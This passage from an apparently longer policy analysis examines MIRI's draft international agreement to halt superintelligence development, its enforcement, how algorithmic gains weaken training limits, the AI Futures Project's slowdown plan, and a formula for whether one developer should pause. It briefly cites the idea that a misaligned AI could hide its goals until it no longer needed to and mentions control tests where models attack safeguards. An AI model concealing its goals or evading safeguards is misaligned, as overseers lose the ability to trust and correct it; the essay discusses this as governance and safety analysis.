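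To enforce the ban, governments would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Their precedent is the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so they would not sell their skills elsewhere. A large secret project would probably attract attention, but Scher and colleagues admit that a handful of people developing a completely different kind of AI on ordinary computers might not, and that verifying the ban would take constant effort.

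### Enforcement

The agreement would treat an attempt to build superintelligence anywhere, including by a government that never signed, as a threat to every country. Members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, or there was no time for them, a member could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips, or bomb the data centre. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and why, limit harm to civilians, and stop once the danger was over. The draft forbids using such an attack to take territory or change a government.

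Other members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that met these conditions. The country under attack might have made no such promise, and its retaliation would be especially dangerous if it had nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues put the threat in writing because they think deterrence works better when everyone knows what will happen. They argue that countries already act this way when a technology frightens them enough, and cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

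### What people could still do, and for how long

Most people who use AI would notice little at first. Companies could keep running the models they had, including existing versions of ChatGPT, and factories could keep making AI chips under supervision. The agreement would also allow new models built for a narrow purpose, like driving a car. But people would lose the next generation of general-purpose models and whatever those models might have done for them.

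The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough, and they want governments to prepare for one lasting decades. They suggest possible conditions for lifting the restrictions. Alignment researchers would first need a record of solving problems over several years, and there would need to be an established consensus that their methods work on superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls against misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to continue the work.

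The Technical Body could propose changes to the limits, and its director could make urgent changes for up to 30 days. Changes lasting longer would need the consent of the Executive Council, as would any amendment to the agreement. The United States and China could therefore end the halt together without anyone else's vote, and either could prevent the other from relaxing it. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making more. Even then, the other members could still attack any project on its territory to build superintelligence.

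These rules settle who would decide, but they don't ensure that those people could tell whether alignment had been solved, which was Soares's other objection in 2022. MIRI acknowledged this difficulty in its 2024 update and noted that Soares's proposal to make people smarter first would largely avoid it, because officials could more easily recognize success. The draft agreement doesn't require making people smarter first, and its suggested conditions still depend on experts agreeing about alignment and on two governments believing them.

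### What the drafters concede

Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it when it was published, but they say the political will to do so does not exist. Adopting it would mean giving up some of AI's benefits and the American lead in the technology, and inspections could expose commercial and military secrets. They accept that governments could abuse some of the powers it would give them, though they think a race to superintelligence is more likely to end in tyranny.

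Scher and colleagues made an important compromise in their draft agreement by leaving AI chips in place so that people can go on using existing AI. A government that threw out the inspectors could therefore start training almost immediately. If countries instead destroyed their AI chips and the factories that make them, anyone who later broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues are optimistic that other countries would notice a violation and act in time.

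They also expect the agreement to become less effective the longer governments wait. It mainly controls training, but developers were already finding ways to get better results by letting a finished model think for longer. Once a finished model can do AI research, inspectors also have to watch what people ask it to do, which is much harder than spotting a large training run. They assume in the draft that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough for this to matter.

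A year later that assumption looks doubtful. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested in 2026 ran on an existing model, and nothing obvious limits such systems to safety work. An agreement signed now would probably need tighter controls on running models than the 2025 draft has, and perhaps a lower cap on training.

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once. They describe a possible route that begins with the United States and China promising not to use AI for cyberattacks on each other's power grids and hospitals. The two countries would then open direct lines between officials and warn each other of major training runs. They would test ways of checking each other's data centres before committing to any limits. Several of these steps would also help build the Off Switch.

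### MIRI's position in autumn 2026

MIRI still wants the halt. MIRI (2025) wrote in December that the world needed to stop the race to superintelligence and that this would take international coordination. Its May 2026 summary presents the draft agreement again with the same limits on training. MIRI answers the complaint that no government wants such a deal by saying that this is often true of a policy "right up until it suddenly isn't", and that a crisis or a surge of public support could change it quickly.

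MIRI's researchers have been working on the parts of the plan most likely to fail. In April 2026 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published a study of how to catch people who secretly spread a training run across many sites during a pause. A July project examined whether slow connections between chips would prevent training, and an August project examined what happens to limits on training when developers get more out of models by running them for longer. In September the team published guides to verification and advice for people who wanted to join the work.

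## Whether a halt is a plan

One complaint about a halt is that it only postpones the problem, because whoever built superintelligence afterwards would still need a way to align it. Delay still has some value, since everyone alive would get the extra years. But MIRI wants people to build superintelligence eventually. For that, the halt has to last until researchers have learned how to align it, and someone has to be able to tell when they have.

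### What people would do with the time

Amodei's old objection to a pause was that nobody had a use for the extra time. He now thinks a year or two of studying current models might greatly reduce the risk, while Scher and colleagues want governments to prepare for a pause lasting decades.

They argue that nobody knows how hard alignment is, so governments should set up a halt that can last, and end it early if the problem turns out to be easy. They also think governments would want at least some years to deal with misuse, mass unemployment and the concentration of power, even if somebody solved alignment quickly.

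Amodei and MIRI have different problems in mind. Current models have plenty of faults that researchers can find, reproduce and correct, and a year of that work would probably do a lot of good. It would help less with a sudden jump, since no model has gone through one yet. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed AI scenarios, gave another reason to expect slow progress in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He said a capable AI with the wrong goals could hide them until it no longer needed to, so researchers can't rely on quick feedback. He also expects researchers to have to stop and redo work several times on the way to superintelligence, and thinks a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research.

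He is more hopeful if AI helps. He finds it plausible that a billion AI researchers as good as human ones, thinking a hundred times as fast and honestly trying to help, could solve the problem in a few years. MIRI's halt is meant to prevent anyone from building such systems. When MIRI's draft agreement came out, some readers objected that alignment research needs more than time. They argued that it also benefits from smarter AI assistants and from experiments on more capable models, and that a ban on AI research would take both away.

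Scher and colleagues answer, much as Byrnes did, that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly and that stronger ones would be more dangerous. They call relying on AI to solve it "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes".

The halt would probably stop less safety research than its critics fear. The draft leaves existing models in place and allows up to 10²³ FLOP of further training on each. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers inside a model). Training a trillion-parameter model on the three million tokens of ethical advice that Kutasov and colleagues used would therefore take about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/5,000 of the limit. Researchers could continue much of this kind of work, as long as inspectors approved the methods. They would need an exception from the agreement's Technical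 Body to train a much more capable model and see whether its alignment lasted. That experiment is the most relevant to a sudden jump, and MIRI considers it the most dangerous.

MIRI's leaders would also use the time to make people smarter. Kokotajlo or one of his co-authors, replying to readers of the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, doubted that this would help soon. The writer thought that greatly raising the whole population's intelligence was almost impossible within 30 years and still very unlikely within 60, and added that many of the people racing to build superintelligence are already very intelligent. In the same discussion, a co-author of a well-known proposal to raise adult intelligence by gene editing called it "very overly optimistic", because it would need big breakthroughs in editing and delivery. A small group of unusually gifted researchers might be enough, but if they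 have to be born first, a ten-year halt would be too short.

A short delay is useful even if it brings no scientific progress. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies move computing power away from making models more capable. They estimate that this would delay a runaway acceleration by about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use it to negotiate a longer agreement.

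### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists have stopped work that might be dangerous before without knowing how to make it safe. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from animal viruses. They had no safe method to offer, and they admitted that they were judging a possible danger with few experimental data.

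As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the feared harms did not appear.

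Berg and his colleagues asked people to wait while they looked for a safe method, and the wait was useful. MIRI can fairly cite this as a case where the halt came before the method.

The case is much less helpful as a precedent for a long halt. Berg's moratorium lasted about seven months, and his letter had already called for the meeting that ended it. It was voluntary, and it covered a few kinds of experiment in a small field with little money at stake. The scientists could also start with harmless genes and move on to riskier ones as they learned. A weakened bacterium doesn't work out why it was weakened and look for a way around it, but Soares expects a capable enough AI to do something like that. If he is right, AI researchers can't resume cautiously and watch what happens, as the biologists did after Asilomar.

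### Who would end the halt, and on what evidence

Some people who favour slower development say MIRI has no exit plan. The draft agreement only suggests conditions for lifting the restrictions. These critics say that if the international body eventually approves more capable systems, the world will be doing what they had recommended, but years later. Defenders of the halt see nothing wrong with that. They say the body could approve new systems when developers produced credible evidence of safety, and that people would know better by then what that evidence should be.

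The two sides disagree about what evidence to require. Some critics would accept proof of *control*, meaning that an AI could not do serious damage even if it tried. Developers can test for this by having a model attack its own safeguards. MIRI's suggested conditions require confidence that the AI is aligned, because after a sudden jump it would face safeguards that developers had tested against a much weaker system.

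But MIRI's conditions for resuming development have a similar weakness. Scher and colleagues suggest that alignment researchers should first build a record of solving problems over several years. During a halt, they would build that record on systems too weak to be dangerous. By Soares's argument, even a long and excellent record would not show that it was safe to resume.

The conditions also require an established consensus that the methods will work on superintelligence, and in principle that consensus could come from theory. Engineers can be confident in a new bridge before any traffic crosses it because they understand the forces involved. Agent foundations was an attempt to understand minds in that way, and MIRI eliminated its agent foundations team in 2024. Anyone who expects a halt to end well has to expect other people to reach that understanding or to find a kind of evidence nobody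 has thought of yet.

Leaders might also end the halt for reasons unrelated to alignment. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders might have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of dropping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. If they came to fear the secret project more, they would resume development whether or not anyone had solved alignment.

One way to avoid these difficulties is never to end the halt. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) lists this among the possible uses of a global pause, which people could "fortify" so that it lasts indefinitely. MIRI would regard an indefinite pause as a tragic waste, but by its own estimates far better than extinction.

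MIRI therefore has a plan for keeping people alive while the problem is unsolved, but only an outline of a plan for what comes after. Developers can't fairly object to that, since Shah and colleagues also leave superintelligence to future work. A company that keeps building will also have to judge whether its methods work on superintelligence, sooner than it would under a halt and with competitors close behind.

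### Countries that stay outside

A halt could also fail if a country ignored it. MIRI takes this risk seriously, and says that a single unaligned superintelligence anywhere would make everyone else's caution useless.

MIRI answers that a coalition doesn't need every country if it controls the chips. Only a few companies design and make AI processors, and three firms in South Korea and the United States dominate the market for the fast memory those processors need. MIRI thinks that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined, outsiders would find it virtually impossible to make competitive AI hardware. Countries outside the coalition could keep the chips they already had, but those would wear out and become obsolete.

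Countries that joined could use the coalition's computers for approved purposes, and richer countries would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Outsiders would face trade restrictions and bans on selling their AI services to members. MIRI worries most about skilled people moving abroad, because few researchers can advance frontier AI. Members would forbid their citizens to fund, teach or assist banned research anywhere, and would pay for safer jobs for former AI developers.

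MIRI hopes that countries will comply with the agreement at least as well as they have with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and cites the sanctions against North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as examples of enforcement. The comparison is not very reassuring, because North Korea left the treaty and built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions, and India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and have them too. The world has survived those failures, but MIRI believes it would not survive even one failure to prevent superintelligence.

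AI may be easier to contain than nuclear weapons, because frontier training requires thousands of specialized chips from a single supply chain. This argument is stronger for a small country starting from nothing than for the agreement's members, which would own most of the world's AI chips. The draft would therefore require a country to disable its large clusters before it leaves, but a government planning to break the agreement might not give notice.

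Readers of the draft also asked why the United States or China would join, when each could suspect the other of trying to slow it down. One reply on behalf of the drafters was that they assume at least some leaders are already very worried about superintelligence. That is a reasonable assumption for designing an agreement, but it means that controlling chips can only hold together a coalition that already exists.

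MIRI also concedes that better algorithms developed outside the coalition could eventually make up for a lack of chips, though it expects this to take a country with little computing power many years. Faster algorithmic progress would shorten that time and make a limit on training ineffective sooner.

### How better algorithms weaken a limit on training

Because algorithms keep improving, a training run at the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP produces a better model every year. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a run at the limit produces a model as good as one that would have needed *gᵗ* times as much compute at the start.

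Scher and colleagues used an estimate of three for *g*. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated it at about six. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of ability to compare models that had no benchmark in common.

The more computation dangerous models need, the more the legal models would have to improve before they mattered. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. That is at most 100 times the limit in the draft. The last column of the table shows how long it would take for a legal run to match a 10²⁶ FLOP run that used 2026 methods.

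| Yearly gain in efficiency | Value of a run at the limit after 3 years | After 5 years | Time until it matches 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold (Ho and colleagues) | 216 times | 7,776 times | 2.6 years |
| Threefold (Scher and colleagues) | 27 times | 243 times | 4.2 years |
| 1.5-fold (illustrative) | 3.4 times | 7.6 times | 11.4 years |

With sixfold gains each year, anyone with a permit could train the equivalent of a 2026 frontier model within three years of the halt starting. The Technical Body could lower the limit, but to keep abilities level it would have to cut it from 10²⁴ to about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP in that time. The draft lets hobbyists carry out larger runs than that without telling anyone.

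The ban on research is supposed to prevent this. The 1.5-fold rate in the table only illustrates what a successful ban might achieve, since nobody has tried one. Because the gains compound, getting from sixfold to 1.5-fold means slowing research until a year's progress takes nearly four and a half years.

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario doubted that regulators could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two. At half speed, a sixfold yearly gain becomes about 2.4-fold, and a training run at the limit is still worth about 15 times as much after three years. The commenter imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about making its AI smoother to use, which academics suspect has also made the model smarter. By the time the American regulator, busy with other complaints, raises this with India, companies in several countries have copied the technique. The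 commenter had more faith in governments' ability to control chips and chip factories, which are physical. MIRI's ban is stricter than the regulation in this example and might have made the Indian research illegal from the start, but someone would still have had to notice it.

Progress might slow even without much enforcement. The sixfold estimate comes from years in which researchers could test their ideas on ever larger clusters. If many improvements only work, or can only be discovered, at large scale, limits on training would also hold back algorithms. But AI now does some of this research, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects that progress could therefore speed up even if training runs don't grow much, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's disclosure. Since June Anthropic has recommended that regulation of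 large developers' models start at 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶.

Efficiency matters even more for secret projects, which don't obey any limit. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for an H100 chip, a hidden site with 1,000 of them would need a little over three years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. After a year in which efficiency rose sixfold, it could get the same result in about six months. Scher and colleagues aren't sure that intelligence agencies could find a site of that size.

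The day after Kaplan's disclosure, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it very bad news for proposed agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. A reply pointed out that "most" Claude models need not include the strongest ones, which may have used considerably more computing power. If the abilities that matter for safety appear only in larger models, inspectors have more leeway than the table suggests. Nobody outside the companies knows how much more, which is a good reason to set the limit low and to expect it to fail sooner than planned. On these numbers, the halt lasts about as long as the research ban holds. If the ban did nothing, the halt would last a few years instead of MIRI's decades.

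### Plan A, a slowdown instead of a halt

The most detailed alternative is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and their co-authors think the present race could easily kill everyone, but they don't propose to stop it. In their recommended scenario, Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow down, and each checks that the other is complying. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. Larsen told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

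Companies would publish all their research on making AI, so that outsiders could see what they were doing and dozens of other companies could catch up. Capabilities would keep rising until the mid-2030s, when AI would be better than the top human experts. The world would then pause at that level while people and AI worked on alignment. If they didn't succeed, the pause could continue indefinitely. Kokotajlo says this slowdown wouldn't feel slow to anyone living through it, since the economy would be roughly doubling every year and only 8% of Americans would have paid work.

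Plan A offers a much better use of the time than MIRI's halt does. Researchers would have AI assistants as capable as themselves, and could test alignment methods on systems much closer to superintelligence. But people would have to build those systems first. Plan A assumes that capabilities will rise gradually enough for governments to stop at a chosen level and for companies to keep control of their systems on the way there. This is a more cautious version of the continuity premise. Slower progress and open research would give people more time to notice trouble, but if a sharp left turn came below the level of top experts, Plan A would have led companies in several countries towards it.

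MIRI's halt requires much less confidence about where a jump might happen, because it stops well short of the frontier. It still requires some confidence that existing models will stay safe while people keep using them, and that no small training run will suddenly produce something dangerous through a better algorithm. Scher and colleagues list such a breakthrough among their reasons for restricting research, since it could come with little warning.

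The main danger is that the halt breaks down before anyone has learned enough. A supporter of Plan A has said that such agreements often collapsed in the group's war games. A collapse could also cause a sudden jump. Shah and colleagues expect capabilities to rise smoothly as long as computing power and research effort do. But if a halt left the chips in place while algorithms quietly improved, the first company to train at full scale afterwards would get years of progress in a single run.

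Plan A could leave a worse situation if it collapsed, because the world would have kept building data centres. Kokotajlo says that a race that resumed after some years might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. The plan therefore calls for countries to destroy the data centres built since the deal if the deal breaks down, which Larsen and his co-authors call "mutually assured compute destruction". Publishing all research also helps anyone with hidden chips, and in the discussion of Kaplan's disclosure one commenter concluded that Plan A's pause could not last as long as its authors had hoped.

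Another reader asked the AI Futures Project why governments with enough resolve for Plan A wouldn't simply destroy the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, so that a new race could not begin for 10 to 20 years. The project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better. One worry was that 100,000 hidden chips would give their owner a great advantage in a world without data centres, though they would give little in a world full of them. The reader answered that hidden chips would wear out after about five years, and that countries willing to blow up their own factories would also bomb a secret project.

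The project calls a shutdown like MIRI's Plan S, and has said that it "might even be better than Plan A". Kokotajlo thinks that even if governments adopted Plan A, the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15%, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He prefers Plan A because he thinks the alternatives are worse. A person who finds a sudden jump likely should prefer the halt, since Plan A spends years approaching the point where one might occur. Someone more worried that any agreement will collapse within a decade has reason to prefer Plan A, which would at least have produced a lot of safety research by then.

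Both plans begin with the United States and China finding the world's AI chips and learning to check how the other side uses them, so governments could put off choosing between the plans for some time. But neither plan is likely to happen. Plan A gives a 5–20% chance that it or something like it will happen, and MIRI said in 2024 that its own efforts were very unlikely to succeed. Developers will probably have to decide what to do without either kind of agreement.

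## Whether one developer has reason to stop when others will not

A developer might agree that its alignment plan would fail in a sudden jump and know of no technical method that would do better. Even if no government is enforcing a halt, it could pause unilaterally, stopping its training of more capable systems without waiting for its rivals. Its best reason not to is that the rivals would carry on, perhaps less carefully.

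### The case for staying in the race

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development if AI systems began improving themselves faster than society could manage. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026), the company warned that a slowdown by one developer could reduce overall safety if less cautious ones kept going.

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that a company needs a lead over its rivals and some market power to take precautions, because monitoring training runs more closely or delaying when something looks risky takes money and time. He expects that if the leading companies paused, the others would catch up and companies would then take bigger risks. Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.

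Amodei founded Anthropic because he thinks the danger depends heavily on how people build AI, and that a careful company can therefore lower the risk from everyone's systems as well as its own. He calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, stopping would also reduce the pressure on Anthropic's rivals to behave well.

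Amodei admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that a company in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's example therefore encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. He considers those practices badly inadequate, so he doesn't think the trade-off is worthwhile. He also points to Amodei's concession that a company can spread good practices without leading.

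Anthropic also seems to have little lead it could use for safety work. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), a long critique, the pseudonymous LessWrong user CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month when it matters. CA23 still credits the company with models that are less misaligned in everyday ways than OpenAI's, and with probably improving some of its competitors' safety practices. Some benefit would be lost if Anthropic stopped, but it may be much less than the company believes.

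### How likely a halt would have to be

A short calculation shows how much this argument can justify. It needs four quantities:

- *R* is the risk of catastrophe if the developer continues.
- *R′* is the risk if it stops and the others go on.
- *H* is the risk under a general halt.
- *h* is the chance that its stopping brings about such a halt.

Assume for simplicity that there will be no halt if the developer continues. If it stops, the risk of catastrophe is

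*h* × *H* + (1 − *h*) × *R′*

This is lower than *R* when

*h* > (*R′* − *R*) / (*R′* − *H*)

The numerator is the harm the developer does by stopping alone, and the denominator is how much safer the world would be if everyone stopped than if only this developer did.

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 20% if a careful developer continues, 22% if it stops while others continue, and 5% under a general halt. If the developer stops, the risk rises by 2 percentage points if nobody follows and falls by 15 if there is a general halt. Stopping therefore lowers the overall risk if it has more than about a 12% chance of bringing about a general halt.

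Now suppose the developer hears a sound criticism of its alignment plan and raises its estimates to 60% if it continues and 62% if it leaves. The threshold falls to about 3.5%. A developer that thought it had a 5% chance of starting a halt would have been right to continue before the criticism, but would now have reason to stop. This result holds whether or not the critic had a better plan.

But criticism doesn't always lower the threshold so much. A careful developer might notice warning signs that a careless one would miss, and this would matter more in a more dangerous world. If the risk without the careful developer is 66% instead of 62%, the threshold is about 10%, close to where it started. So the developer has to ask whether the criticism applies equally to its rivals, or whether its own care would still make a difference.

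The reply weakens a careful developer's best reason for staying in the race. If no available agenda handles a sudden jump, the developer's methods fail in one just as its rivals' do, and its care helps only if the jump never comes. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a jump that ends in catastrophe whoever is building, and that otherwise the risks are 20% and 22% as before. The overall risk is then 60% if the developer continues and 61% if it leaves, which puts the threshold at about 1.8%. A company can't easily maintain both that nobody's methods would survive a jump and that, if one came, the world would be safer because the company was using its own. It could answer that it would see the jump coming and stop in time, but Soares argues that there may be no warning.

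The critics' lack of a technical method affects only the risk under a halt. It doesn't change what developers are building or how likely their systems are to go wrong. But if nobody found a method during the halt either, people might eventually resume work no better prepared than before. In the original example, raising the risk under a halt from 5% to 15% raises the threshold chance of bringing one about from 12% to 29%. When the risk of continuing is 60%, the same change raises it only from 3.5% to 4.3%. If a halt were as dangerous as continuing, no chance of bringing one about would be high enough to justify stopping.

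| Case | *R* | *R′* | *H* | Chance of a halt needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20% | 22% | 5% | 12% |
| Sound criticism, same gap between developers | 60% | 62% | 5% | 3.5% |
| Sound criticism, gap grows in proportion | 60% | 66% | 5% | 10% |
| Half the risk comes from a jump that defeats everyone | 60% | 61% | 5% | 1.8% |
| Original example, with a more dangerous halt | 20% | 22% | 15% | 29% |
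| Sound criticism, with a more dangerous halt | 60% | 62% | 15% | 4.3% |

Someone who says "MIRI has no plan either" therefore has a relevant point if they mean that a halt would probably end badly. They would then have to say how badly, and MIRI's own record is only a small part of the evidence, because anyone might find the method during a halt.

The weakest part of the calculation is the gap between the first two risks. Nobody can estimate either risk to within 2 percentage points, so the gap may not be positive. If Mowshowitz is right that a leading company makes its rivals race harder, that company could lower the risk by stopping, even if no other company stopped.

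There is a little evidence about whether rivals would follow. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September 2026 the four biggest AI developers, which had rarely agreed on anything before, all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours. Endorsing a slower pace is much easier than stopping, but the episode weakens the claim that competitors will never move together.

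It also led to a lawsuit. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes an antitrust claim that the companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming their paying subscribers. A company that stops on its own has made no agreement, so it should face less legal risk from a claim like this, though rivals that want to negotiate how to follow it may face more.

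A 12% chance that one company's pause would lead to a worldwide halt looks optimistic, since at least the American and Chinese governments would have to take part. A chance of 2% or 3% is harder to dismiss, especially if the company were the leader and told governments exactly why it had stopped.

### What the calculation leaves out

So far the calculation includes only the risk of catastrophe. A halt would also delay or prevent AI's benefits, and a developer can include that loss by asking how much extra risk people should accept to avoid it. If the answer is 5 percentage points, the developer treats a halt as carrying a 10% risk instead of 5%, which raises the threshold in the original example from 12% to about 17%.

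The loss would be much larger if development never restarted. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) thinks a pause would probably cause an AI winter, a long collapse in investment. Progress now depends on enormous spending and the expectation of more, and wolajacy doubts that anyone could easily rebuild that momentum. wolajacy argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

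Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds the fear of a permanent stop hard to understand, because people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is so valuable. She compares the worry to that of someone on fire who won't let anybody put it out in case they never get warm again. She is probably right that a permanent stop is unlikely. Even MIRI's draft agreement would leave the chips and existing models in place, so developers wouldn't be starting again from nothing. A slow and expensive restart is more plausible, which is a reason to count some lost benefits but not to treat them as lost forever.

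Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, also worries that an international effort to restrain AI could concentrate control of the technology in too few hands or give ground to authoritarian governments. A badly run effort could produce a political backlash without making anyone safer. He still wants people to build the ability to stop. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He thinks arguments about restraint sometimes pass too quickly over the basic point that safety work takes time, and that humanity may not survive without enough of it. He says that if opponents of restraint admit this is a realistic possibility, their position amounts to "our plan is to die" in that case.

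The formula also treats a halt as all or nothing. If one company's pause persuaded its rivals to slow down by half, the risk might fall without any halt, so the developer would need a smaller chance of a complete halt to justify pausing. It would need a larger chance if the halt might come after someone has built superintelligence, when it would be useless. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) suggests a median date of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows down. Jurkovic thinks avoiding catastrophe may well require a pause or a drastic slowdown within 6 to 12 months, which is faster than most governments act, so he recommends pressing the companies to pause or slow down without waiting for governments.

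### Alexander's case against stopping unilaterally

On 31 October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander published an essay against "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), his name for the view that companies that take alignment seriously must stop regardless of what their rivals do. Under SURA, these companies' employees, including those who work on alignment, should also quit, and countries should restrict AI even if other countries won't.

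Alexander would prefer a global pause, and thinks people would be most likely to survive under one. But he worries about what happens if nobody can arrange it, so he wants to keep a fallback he calls Plan C, in which the companies that care about alignment stay as far ahead of the others as they can. When their systems are about to reach superintelligence, they stop together and "burn the lead", spending however many months they have on alignment research with the help of those systems. They then release a superintelligence just before a less careful company does. He calls this dangerous, but finds it hard to think of anything better if the race continues.

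If careful companies have already stopped, Plan C is no longer available. Alexander accuses some campaigners of giving it up for an "infinitesimal" improvement, or none, in the chance of a global pause. In terms of the formula, he thinks the chance of starting a halt is close to zero and the harm from leaving the race is substantial. If both are true, he is right that the developer should continue.

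However, Plan C depends heavily on the continuity premise. The companies have to recognize that they are nearing a dangerous level of capability before they reach it, and their systems have to remain trustworthy enough to help with the research. In a sharp left turn, a system might go from manageable to unmanageable during one training run, before the company could use its lead. The less confident a developer is that capabilities will rise smoothly, the less reason it has to preserve Plan C.

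Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarizes the beliefs that Alexander says could make SURA reasonable. People might think that alignment is very likely to fail, at least in a race, or that racing uses up valuable time. They might also expect public resignations to help bring about a pause, or believe that racing is simply wrong. The first three beliefs can go into the formula. If alignment will probably fail in a race, a careful company has little advantage over a careless one. If racing uses up time, the careful company's departure might itself reduce the risk. If resignations help, they raise the chance of a halt.

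Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a global pause is the best option but probably won't happen, so a large share of the good outcomes come from Plan C, the fallback. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that stopping development and warning people would hurt Plan C much. He says extreme versions could, but he tentatively expects reasonable versions to help even Plan C.

### Pauses that end if nobody follows

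Alexander's critics also complained that he had chosen an easy target, since a company can stop without promising to stay stopped. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, who helped develop debate as an alignment method, defends a pause that ends if it doesn't persuade others to join. He imagines a company like OpenAI or Anthropic announcing that it has stopped all frontier training, and perhaps smaller experiments aimed at new capabilities. Its researchers would keep their jobs and move to alignment work or to products based on existing models.

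The company would define the pause for itself. Irving considers this a large practical advantage, because the company could decide which of its own teams and projects to include instead of negotiating a definition that suits everyone. It would offer to adapt the definition later as other companies and countries joined.

A temporary pause is easier to justify than leaving the race for good, because the developer gives up only part of its lead. In the original example, leaving raised the risk from 20% to 22%. Suppose that pausing for a few months and then resuming would raise it only to 20.5%. The pause would need about a 3% chance of leading to a halt to be worth the added risk, instead of 12%. But if the developer's lead is less than a month, even a short pause could use up all of it.

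A temporary pause might not be as persuasive as a permanent one, because a rival could wait for it to end and benefit from the extra time. But a permanent pause gives a rival that cares only about winning no reason to follow, because its competitor is gone whatever it does. Under Irving's version, the competitor resumes development unless the rival stops too. That would appeal most to a company that wanted to stop but was afraid of being the only one.

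Irving also disagrees with Alexander about how simple the game theory is. He argues that an agreement to pause on certain conditions, which Alexander seems to want, isn't necessarily easier to get than an outright pause. Companies would have to promise to act on ambiguous evidence about what other companies are doing, and they seldom act on such evidence. Irving's own proposal has the same problem. If a rival cancels one training run but continues its research, the company that paused first has to decide whether that counts as following. It would help if that company said in advance what would count and how long it would wait.

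Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project proposes a similar sequence, with China as the rival, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the pause is serious. Negotiators would then try very hard to reach an agreement. Development would resume only if they failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race whatever happened, and then as slowly as possible without letting China win. This answers Alexander's complaint that SURA includes no plan for a race that continues.

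### Whether building is wrong whatever rivals do

The formula covers only consequences. Some people think it leaves out the most important objection, that nobody should build something that might kill everyone, even if somebody else will. This is a deontological view, which holds that some actions are wrong in themselves, even if they lead to good results.

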